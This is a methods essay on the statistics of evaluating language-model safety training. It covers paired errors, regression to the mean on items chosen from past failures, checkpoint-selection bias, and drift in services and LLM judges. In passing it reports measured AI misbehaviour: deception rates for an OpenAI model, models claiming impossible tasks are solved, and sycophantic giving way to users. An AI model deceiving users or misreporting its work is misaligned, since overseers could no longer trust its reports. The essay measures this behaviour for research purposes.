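The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. To find it here, give each item a change score: −1 if the model failed it only at baseline, +1 if it failed it only at posttest, and 0 otherwise. The mean change is

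(35 − 70)/500 = −0.07,

which is the 7-point fall. The variance of the change scores is

(35 + 70)/500 − 0.07² = 0.2051,

and the standard error of their mean is √(0.2051/500) = 0.0203, or about 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a fall of 11.0.

Someone who knew only the two failure rates would have to treat them as independent. The standard error would then be

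√(0.24 × 0.76/500 + 0.17 × 0.83/500) = 0.0254,

or about 2.5 points. That would be right for two separate sets of 500 items. It is too large here because a conversation that is hard for the model before training tends to be hard for it afterwards, and comparing each item with itself removes this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain "free", and recommends reporting paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. In this example, an unpaired study would need about 790 items at each measurement to be as precise as the paired one with 500.

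McNemar's test, applied to the same data, uses only the 105 items whose result changed and ignores the 395 whose result stayed the same. If training had no effect, each of the 105 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. A split as uneven as 70 to 35 would then occur less than once in a thousand trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report of safety results released with the model, applies this test to eight categories of forbidden content. Compared with the previous model, the share of acceptable replies fell by 7.7 points for hate and by 5.1 points for sexual content, but only the smaller fall was statistically significant. This can happen if the two test sets differ in size or in how many items changed in each direction. The card's table of scores doesn't include these figures, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

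Testing eight categories also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the categories are independent and each has a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 34%. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a study of whether models report impossible tasks as solved, uses Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Related items and repeated samples

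The 2.0-point standard error assumes that the 500 items are independent. Test sets often break this assumption. SycoBench-600, for instance, has about two items for each underlying question. If the 500 conversations are 100 conversations in five wordings each, a model that learns to handle one wording will probably handle the other four, and the set contains less information than 500 independent items would.

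The remedy is a clustered standard error. Researchers add up the deviations from the mean change within each group of related items, and then treat the groups, not the items, as independent:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups (Σ over items in the group (dᵢ − d̄))² ],

where dᵢ is the change score of an item, d̄ is the mean change and n is the number of items. When every group has m items and the change scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, this is roughly the ordinary standard error multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows from 2.0 to 3.5 points. The confidence interval now runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a fall of 13.9, so a result that seemed almost certain barely excludes zero.

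In real data, the correction can be large or small. Miller calculated it for three tests using Anthropic's models. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in many languages. It added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites newer work by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

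Asking the model each item several times creates another kind of group. Let x be the probability that the model fails a given item, and K the number of replies it gives to each. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

[Var(x) + (average sampling variance)/K] / n.

Collecting more replies per item reduces only the second part of the variance. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two replies per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Researchers should average the replies to each item before calculating the standard error, because treating ten replies to each of 500 items as 5,000 independent results would make the study look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles both pairing and repeated replies.

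If researchers want to know only how the model handles these 500 conversations, the only chance error comes from sampling its responses, and they can nearly eliminate it by sampling more responses to each conversation. If they want to generalize to other conversations of this kind, they also need to account for error from the choice of conversations, which they can reduce only by adding more conversations. Neither error estimate includes the variation between training runs with different seeds.

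Testing the unchanged baseline model twice can also expose errors in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. Any consistent difference between them must come from the method.

### How choosing failures creates an improvement

The formulas above aren't enough when a study's items were chosen because the model did badly on them. Developers have good reason to choose items this way, since serious lapses are rare and a test the model nearly always passes can't show much progress. So they collect conversations that went badly, train the model to do better, and run the same conversations again.

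Some improvement would appear even without the training. Whether a model fails an item on a given occasion depends partly on how difficult the item is for it and partly on chance. A set of failed items therefore includes some that the model usually passes, and it will probably pass many of these when measured again. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme first score to score less extremely the next time.

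Let p be the probability that the unchanged model fails a particular item, and let μ be the average of p over all items. A randomly chosen item fails once with probability E[p] = μ, where E stands for the average over items, and fails twice in a row with probability E[p²]. Among items that failed once, the proportion that will fail again is therefore

E[p²]/E[p] = μ + Var(p)/μ.

If every item has the same failure probability, Var(p) is zero and the selected items' failure rate returns fully to the average. If every item either always fails or always passes, the formula gives 100% and there is no regression. Real tests fall between these extremes.

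The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the middle ground. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the mean failure probability is 10%. The model nearly always passes most of the items and fails a few of them often. The variance is 0.015, so the proportion of selected items that fail again is

0.10 + 0.015/0.10 = 0.25.

In a pool of 10,000 such items, about 1,000 fail on the first run. On the second run, about 250 of those fail again, and so do about 750 of the 9,000 that passed. The failure rate of the whole pool is 10% both times, but a researcher who kept only the 1,000 failures would see a "100% baseline" fall by 75 points without any training. If training halved every failure probability, the selected items would go from 100% to 12.5%, and only 12.5 points of the 87.5-point fall would be due to the training.

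Researchers can reduce the effect by sampling each item more than once before choosing. If an item fails k times in n baseline samples, Bayes's rule changes the distribution of its failure probability from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its expected failure rate in a new sample is the mean of that distribution:

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

This is a weighted average of the observed rate k/n and the overall mean μ, with a weight of n/(n + a + b) on the observed rate. In this example a + b = 5, so the observed rate gets a sixth of the weight after one sample, half after five and nine tenths after 45.

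| Baseline samples per item | Expected rate for items that failed every time | Expected rate for items that failed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | – |
| 2 | 36% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 37% |
| 20 | 82% | 42% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |

With ten samples, items that failed half the time can still be expected to "improve" by 13 points even though the model has not changed. Requiring an item to fail every time is hardly practical with many samples, since only about 20 of the 10,000 items would fail five times out of five.

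The 75-point figure depends heavily on how much the items differ. With Beta(5, 45), the average failure rate is still 10%, but the items are much more alike, and only 12% of the selected ones fail again. With Beta(0.05, 0.45), they differ more and 70% fail again. Data on real models can show where a particular kind of test falls. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave several small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, and sampled ten answers to each. For Llama 3, which got 37% right, the reliability of a single answer was 0.78. This means that 78% of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between questions. A question that the model got wrong once would then be wrong again with a probability of

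0.78 + 0.22 × 0.63 = 0.92.

So on these questions, selection would produce a false gain of about 8 points. Answers to factual questions with fixed options are probably more repeatable than occasional lapses in open conversation, but researchers can measure the false gain in their own test by running the baseline a second time on the selected items.

### Deterministic decoding

With greedy decoding, a model in principle gives the same reply every time, which removes the problem of chance variation for the unchanged model. An item that failed once will fail again, so a second baseline run on the failed items will also give a 100% failure rate.

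The problem returns whenever the weights change. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order and alter the rest of the reply. Some items that the model narrowly failed will now pass, and some that it narrowly passed will now fail. A test made up only of past failures includes the new passes but none of the new failures, so almost any change to the weights looks like an improvement.

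Suppose a model fails 50 of 500 items under greedy decoding. Researchers give a copy sham training, and it also fails 50 items, but only 30 of them are the same. The failure rate over all 500 items is 10% before and after, but on the 50 items that failed at baseline, it drops from 100% to 60%. If the properly trained copy fails 15 of those 50, its failure rate on them is 30%, and the active content of the training accounts for 30 points of the 70-point fall.

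Studies of model updates suggest that such reshuffling is common. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with its update, Llama 3.1. Average accuracy over ten samples rose by only 1.6 points, but under greedy decoding the result changed on 329 of 1,997 questions. On 83 of those, the ten-sample comparison showed no reliable change, so the answer had flipped even though its probability had moved little. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), an earlier study of language software, also found that updated models failed cases the old ones had passed, and that different fine-tuning seeds could produce different patterns of failure.

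Cacioli also found that questions with low baseline accuracy mostly improved and those with high accuracy mostly got worse. In Llama, 163 of the low-accuracy questions reliably improved and none reliably deteriorated. The analysis partly guarantees this pattern, which looks like regression to the mean. It left out questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question that Llama 3 never answered correctly stayed in only if Llama 3.1 answered it correctly at least once. Accuracy that starts near zero also has almost no room to fall.

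Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily reduce chance error. In one of Miller's examples, the failure probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable answer, which turns each probability into a 0 or a 1. The variance is then as large as with one random sample per item, and repeating the test can't reduce it.

Choosing items that other models failed is safer, because the baseline model's own bad luck doesn't affect the choice. The resulting score is still a poor measure of performance in ordinary use. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar, kept items that at least two of five models got wrong. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36 on these items and 0.89 on a comparison set of more typical errors. The comparison set included only items that at most one of the five models got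 wrong, so selection lowered the first score and raised the second.

For the same reason, no fixed factor converts scores on hard items into rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of gender bias with over 600 prompts to which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased replies. OpenAI regarded these prompts as about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides newer models' scores by ten. In the Beta example, the failure rate on the selected items is also ten times the average on the run that selected them (100% against 10%). But an equally good new model would fail only 25% of them, and dividing by ten would give 2.5% when the true rate is 10%. Dividing by ten is valid only if the factor of ten also holds for the new model.

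### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. It gives the share of each version's replies that complied with the company's guidelines on sets of difficult conversations, and estimates how much undesired replies fell in production traffic (conversations with actual users). To put the two measures on the same scale, the third column of the table converts the compliance scores into a reduction in failures.

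| Area | Compliant on the test set | Reduction in failures on the test set | Claimed reduction in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

On the mental health test set, failures fell from 73 to 8 in every 100 replies, a reduction of 89%, so about a ninth of them remained. In production, about a third remained. The gap for emotional reliance is similar. For self-harm, however, the claimed reduction is slightly larger in production than on the test set.

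OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, gives more exact scores for two of the three sets: 27.3% and 92.6% for mental health, and 50.7% and 97.6% for emotional reliance. It also lists two self-harm tests, on which compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Both baselines are above the 77% in the announcement, so averaging them could not produce that figure, which must come from a different set or a different way of scoring.

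The addendum also says that OpenAI built the sets around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Selecting cases this way creates the conditions for regression to the mean. To calculate the size of the effect, we would need to know which models' failures OpenAI used and whether the August scores came from new replies. If OpenAI collected failures from the August model and then ran that model again, the 27% already includes the improvement expected from generating new replies. The remaining bias would be the advantage that any altered model has on items chosen because another model failed them.

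That advantage probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes scores on the same set for GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. It complied 46.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the August version of GPT-5 Instant and 94.4% for the October version. Being a different model was clearly not enough to pass. However, GPT-5 Thinking is only a rough substitute for a sham-trained copy, because it differs from GPT-5 Instant in many ways and the set may include some of its own failures.

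The gap between the test sets and production has other possible causes. Training may help more with the worst conversations than with milder ones. The production figures may also reflect changes outside the model, since OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and attributes the self-harm figure to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model. Detection errors may also contribute. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find them. If 25 of every 100 apparent failures were false alarms that training couldn't affect, a 90% reduction in the 75 real ones would leave 32.5 apparent failures (7.5 real and 25 false). The measured reduction would be 67.5%, close to what OpenAI claims for production, even with no regression to the mean on the test set.

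Selected items don't always show the larger gain. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the rate of deception in production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reduction of 79%. On a set labelled adversarial, it fell from 11.8% to 5.4%, or by 54%. The October figures are good evidence that the new version handled these difficult conversations much better. They are also consistent with selection having modestly inflated the gain, but they don't show by how much. OpenAI's comparisons by clinicians don't help with this, because they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, not the August version.

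OpenAI reported results on the two new sets for two more generations of the model:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 27.3% (later 25.1%) | 50.7% (later 68.8%) |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 92.6% (later 94.4%) | 97.6% (later 98.6%) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% |

The figures marked "later" come from the November card, which rescored both versions of GPT-5 Instant. The August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points in about two weeks, and the only explanation given was an earlier warning that the new tests might evolve. With the later baseline, the gain from August to October falls from 47 points to 30. The successors kept most of the improvement, but they are new models that received many kinds of further training, so their scores are at best a loose follow-up of the October update.

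GPT-5.1 Instant scored somewhat worse than its predecessor on the mental health set, but early measurements in actual use showed a slight improvement. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that improvement, so the two results may not conflict.

The series ends there because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) replaces the two sets with simulated conversations that develop in response to the model. It also scores the share of all the model's messages that comply, instead of judging only the last one. GPT-5.3 Instant's 98.5% for mental health on this test therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.2 Instant's 99.5% on the old one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) claims a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no starting rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims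 in general terms that replies to challenging requests from production are safer.

OpenAI has since compared difficult prompts with ordinary traffic for predicting production rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers had a new model, GPT-5.4, write replies in past conversations. They then looked at types of misbehaviour whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a baseline built from challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, close to chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the usage data. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the result is a reason not to treat a score on hard cases as a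 forecast for ordinary users.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Picking the best result among several models causes the same error as picking the worst items. Training produces many checkpoints, and developers want to keep the best one. If they choose it by its score on a test and then report that same score, the score tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality because it partly reflects good luck.

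Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints that all have a true failure rate of 20%. On 500 independent items, each score has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.8 points. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below their common mean. The "best" checkpoint will therefore score about 17.2%, although it is no better than the others. With a hundred checkpoints, the expected best score is about 15.5%.

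Testing all the checkpoints on the same items reduces the overestimate somewhat, because an unusually easy set of items raises all their scores equally. If their chance errors have a correlation of 0.4, the best of ten will look about 2.1 points better than it is, instead of 2.8. That is still as large as the standard error in the 500-item example at the start. The baseline's score isn't inflated in this way, because the baseline is usually a single model that nobody chose for its high score.

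Checkpoints usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the chance errors one of 1.8 points, the real share of the lead is on average

1²/(1² + 1.8²) ≈ 0.24.

A checkpoint that beats the average by 3 points should then beat it by only about 0.7 points on a new test. The same calculation applies when a team chooses between training recipes, data mixtures or instructions to the model.

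An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score doesn't correct for this, because it ignores the losing scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to extend Miller's paired comparison to any number of models, testing whether their scores differ by more than chance would produce. This test is useful before choosing a winner, since the models may not really differ, but it doesn't make the winner's score an unbiased estimate.

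### Fresh samples, unselected items and a separate final test

Researchers who want to keep a set of known failures can use one baseline run to choose the items, discard that run's results, and measure the baseline again with new samples alongside the posttest. In the Beta example, the new baseline would be 25% instead of 100%, and an ineffective treatment would show no change from that baseline on average. Under greedy decoding, a new run gives the same results, so researchers need either a sham-trained copy for comparison or items chosen without using the baseline model's results.

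A neater solution is to select types of item and then write new examples of each. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* did this with families of automatically generated engineering tasks. The study first tested Claude Sonnet 5 on three development items from each family, and kept a family if the model failed at least two of them by a strict standard and at least one by a looser one. It then generated new items with no overlapping parameters and froze them before any model saw them, so chance results on the development items could not carry over to the final ones. The results still apply only to families that were difficult for Sonnet 5, and some families may have been selected because their three development items happened to be unusually hard.

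Unselected items let researchers draw conclusions about ordinary use, but studying rare behaviour this way takes a very large sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies in typical ChatGPT conversations might break its rules on harassment, before other safeguards act. A random sample of 500 replies would probably contain none of these, and finding a hundred would take nearly 180,000. Researchers can use a smaller sample if they oversample risky conversations with known probabilities and then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. A conversation with ten times the usual chance of selection then counts a tenth as much in the average.

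OpenAI made its estimates for GPT-5.5 by taking real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and having GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply. It also had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own last replies. The rates in those rewritten replies sometimes differed clearly from GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates in production. Since the model was the same, OpenAI took this as a sign of bias in the method. Without this check, OpenAI could have mistaken some of the bias for a difference between the models.

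Most researchers have no access to such data. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing mental health safety evaluations rely mainly on small, simulated test sets, and that it is unknown how these relate to the language of real users. An outside study can still avoid regression to the mean by choosing its items before seeing any results, but it has to limit its conclusions to the kind of conversation it tested.

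To avoid bias from checkpoint selection, researchers compare the checkpoints on a development set, pick one, and test it and the baseline on a separate final set. If they have only 500 items and split them in half between the two sets, the standard error of a change like the one in the opening example rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points. Even so, a less precise estimate without the bias is usually more useful than a more precise one that favours the chosen checkpoint. If a disappointing result leads them to try another checkpoint, the final set has become part of the selection, and they need new items for the next test.

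Readers can judge this only if they know when and how the developers made each test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added details about which alignment tests it had built after training. A test built after training can't have guided the choice of checkpoint during training. It can still mislead if developers fill it with another model's failures and then use that model as the baseline.

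## Drift in the model, the service and the judge

Researchers who run both the tested model and the judge on their own machines can keep nearly everything but the training the same between baseline and posttest. Many studies instead test a model through one company's service and score its replies with another company's model. Either company can make an unannounced change between the two measurements, and the score may then change for reasons unrelated to the training.

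The company may replace a model's weights but keep the product name. It may also keep the weights but serve them differently, by editing the system prompt (instructions that come before every conversation), sending requests to other machines, storing the weights at lower numerical precision or introducing a fault. The scoring may also change because of a new version of the judge, a reworded rubric or an update to the test software.

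| What changes | Does a fixed version name for the tested model rule it out? | What gives better protection |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise | A downloaded checkpoint |
| The service | No | Running the model on one's own machines, with recorded settings |
| The scoring | No | A fixed judge, with its instructions and the test software saved |

Companies often offer model versions with a date in the name and promise not to change them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify this. Even if a company keeps the weights fixed, it can change the rest of the service. Three times in 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

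### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute over drift began in July 2023, when many users already believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The test used 500 different numbers, not just 17077 as Fortune (2023) implied, but all of them were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

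*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and in the same range as the original numbers, between 1,000 and 20,000. It left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that models couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called the numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

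Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and f the share of composites that it also calls prime. A test made up only of primes measures h. A test with equal numbers of primes and composites measures

(h + 1 − f)/2,

which is 50% for any model that gives the same answer every time, whichever answer that is.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If the test had as many composites as primes and the scores on primes were the same as in the original paper, the March version identified about 70% of the composites correctly (2 × 84 − 97.6) and the June version nearly all of them. The June version was therefore calling almost every number composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found.

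The 70% and Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version called almost every composite prime can both be true, because the revised paper included composites with small factors. About 95% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30. A model that detects many small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do fairly well on ordinary composites but fail on the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

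The original figures therefore show only that GPT-4 had begun to answer one kind of question differently. The revised figures support the stronger claim that, with this prompt, the June version was worse at telling primes from ordinary composites, but they don't show that it had lost the ability. Both groups found that the June version tended to ignore the instruction to think step by step, and another prompt might have restored the reasoning. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. For a study of how a model converses, ignoring an instruction is a real change even if the model keeps the underlying ability.

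The dispute also covered a result that the scoring rule had reversed. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code was correct. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything that was not code, the share of programs that passed rose from 52% to 70% over the same period.

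The revised paper also includes results more directly about conversation. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, according to human labels. Its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 kept answering the survey, but 27% of its answers changed between the two versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, so sampling alone could not explain the change.

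As Chauvin and colleagues note, the study compared versions that OpenAI openly distinguished. The results therefore show how much can change under the same product name, but not that a fixed version drifts.

### Detecting a change in the service

An outsider who suspects that a service has changed can collect replies to the same prompts from two sources, or at two times, and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing*. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could compare each company's service with the original model.

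Their test counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. If the service runs the original model, a reply from the service should resemble a reply from the original about as much as two replies from the same source resemble each other. Write k(y, y′) for the number of matching positions, P for the original and Q for the service. The test estimates

E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)],

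where P and P′ are separate replies from the original, and Q and Q′ separate replies from the service. The result is zero on average if the two sources are the same. To find out how large it can get by chance, researchers can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it.

In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the test detected alterations such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's weights, some by more than a different model would have. Each check cost less than a dollar. These results are now two years old and are weak evidence about any particular service today, but they show that companies can serve noticeably different versions of a model under the same name.

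Nobody outside the company has the original weights of a closed model, so an outsider can only compare the service with its own past behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to do this for services that report the probabilities of likely tokens. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because the service processes each request together with other users' requests. The method therefore averages them for each token over many requests and calculates

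S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|.

In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with published weights. They watched the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, which gives a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a study with three months between baseline and posttest would have about a 19% chance of spanning at least one. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They had only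 6.9 years of combined observation on the OpenAI endpoints, so finding no changes is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The alarm threshold was high, so the count probably excludes small changes, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. A superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text probably caused one alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the conversational test, but it is not evidence that the model now talks to people differently.

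Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Researchers can monitor the others through the text they return. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text collected at different times using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples have the same distribution. This method can also detect subtle changes to the prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such monitoring cheaper for users with no special access.

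### Faults that the provider missed

A company can also change its service without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made replies from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. The first fault began on August 5 and at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

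The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer. The third came from the software that selects each token, which on some hardware could drop the most probable one. Anthropic had seen a related problem with greedy decoding in December 2024, so using greedy decoding does not protect a study from such faults.

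A fault that affects 16% of requests can move an average rate by at most 16 percentage points, and a fault that affects 0.8% can move it by less than one. These limits apply only to averages over all traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a long conversation that started on the wrong server probably stayed there. A study with a few long conversations could therefore have had many of its replies affected, or none. Exposure also depended on where the researcher bought access. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

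Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. An outside researcher can reduce the risk of mistaking a temporary fault for a difference between models by spreading each measurement over several days and alternating requests to the old and new models, so that a fault is likely to affect both.

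### When the judge changes

Researchers often replace a judge with a newer model that seems likely to score more accurately, but the change can also affect how strictly the judge marks the same work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such version changes in essay scoring, and all five shifted strictness by more than chance would explain. The direction varied between companies and even between successive versions from the same company, so researchers can't correct for an update by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

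The study's advance prediction was that updates would change severity but leave a standard index of rating agreement about the same. Instead, agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. It rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 with Sonnet 4.6 (1 is perfect agreement). Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two families on the same replies and also found that a newer or larger judge was not reliably better. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (weights) brought a robust gain, and no step between successive MiniMax releases did.

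Changing the judge's instructions can change the scores even if the judge stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), which looks for ways to tell a drifting judge from a drifting system, imitates such a change by adding a few lines to the scoring prompt that tell the judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Recording only the judge's version name would not reveal that the scoring had become harsher.

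### Re-scoring the old transcripts

If a team has saved its baseline transcripts, it can have the new judge score them. Suppose the old judge found that a model gave way to users in 30% of conversations before training. At posttest, a new judge finds that the trained model gives way in 18%. The new judge then scores the baseline transcripts and puts the rate before training at 22%.

| | Old judge | New judge |
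|---|---|---|
| Old model's transcripts | 30% | 22% |
| New model's transcripts | Not measured | 18% |

The apparent fall of 12 points then has two parts:

30 − 18 = (30 − 22) + (22 − 18).

Eight points of the fall come from the change of judge and four from the change of model, provided that the new judge shifts both models' scores equally. In that case, the old judge would have scored the new model at 26%. If it would instead have scored it at 20%, the model improved by 10 points by the old judge's standard and by 4 by the new one's, and no single figure describes how much of the fall is due to the judge. A team that still has the old judge can settle this by using it to score the new model.

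A new judge is unlikely to shift both models' failure rates equally when those rates are very different. Suppose the new judge flags 22 of every 30 replies that the old judge flagged, whichever model wrote them, and flags no others. The old judge would then have put the new model's failure rate at 18% × 30/22, or 24.5%, making the improvement 5.5 points instead of 4. A milder judge lowers a high failure rate by more points than a low one, so a successful intervention itself tends to make the shifts unequal.

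When OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-5 Instant new scores in November 2025, the scores shifted unequally. On the emotional reliance test, the August version's failure rate fell by 18.1 points and the October version's by one point, although the proportional falls were similar, at 37% and 42%. On the mental health test, the August version's failure rate rose slightly and the October version's fell, so even a proportional correction would not have worked. New replies may account for some of the difference.

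### Errors that favour one model

The four-point improvement in the example doesn't depend on an equal shift, because the new judge scored both models. It does depend on the judge making the same kinds of error on both. Suppose both models really give way in 20% of conversations, and the new judge wrongly flags 7.5% of acceptable replies from either. It catches 80% of the old model's failures but only 60% of the new model's, which are more politely worded. Its reported rates will be

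0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.075 = 22%

for the old model and

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.075 = 18%

for the new one. The whole improvement would then be an error of the judge.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found errors of this type in judges of coding systems, where researchers can check a judge's verdict by running the code. The study used three judges to compare 20 pairs of systems, each an older and a newer version. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison. In eight, the judge's scores alone would have established an improvement that the results of running the code did not. In a separate test of customer-service systems, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference scoring ignored.

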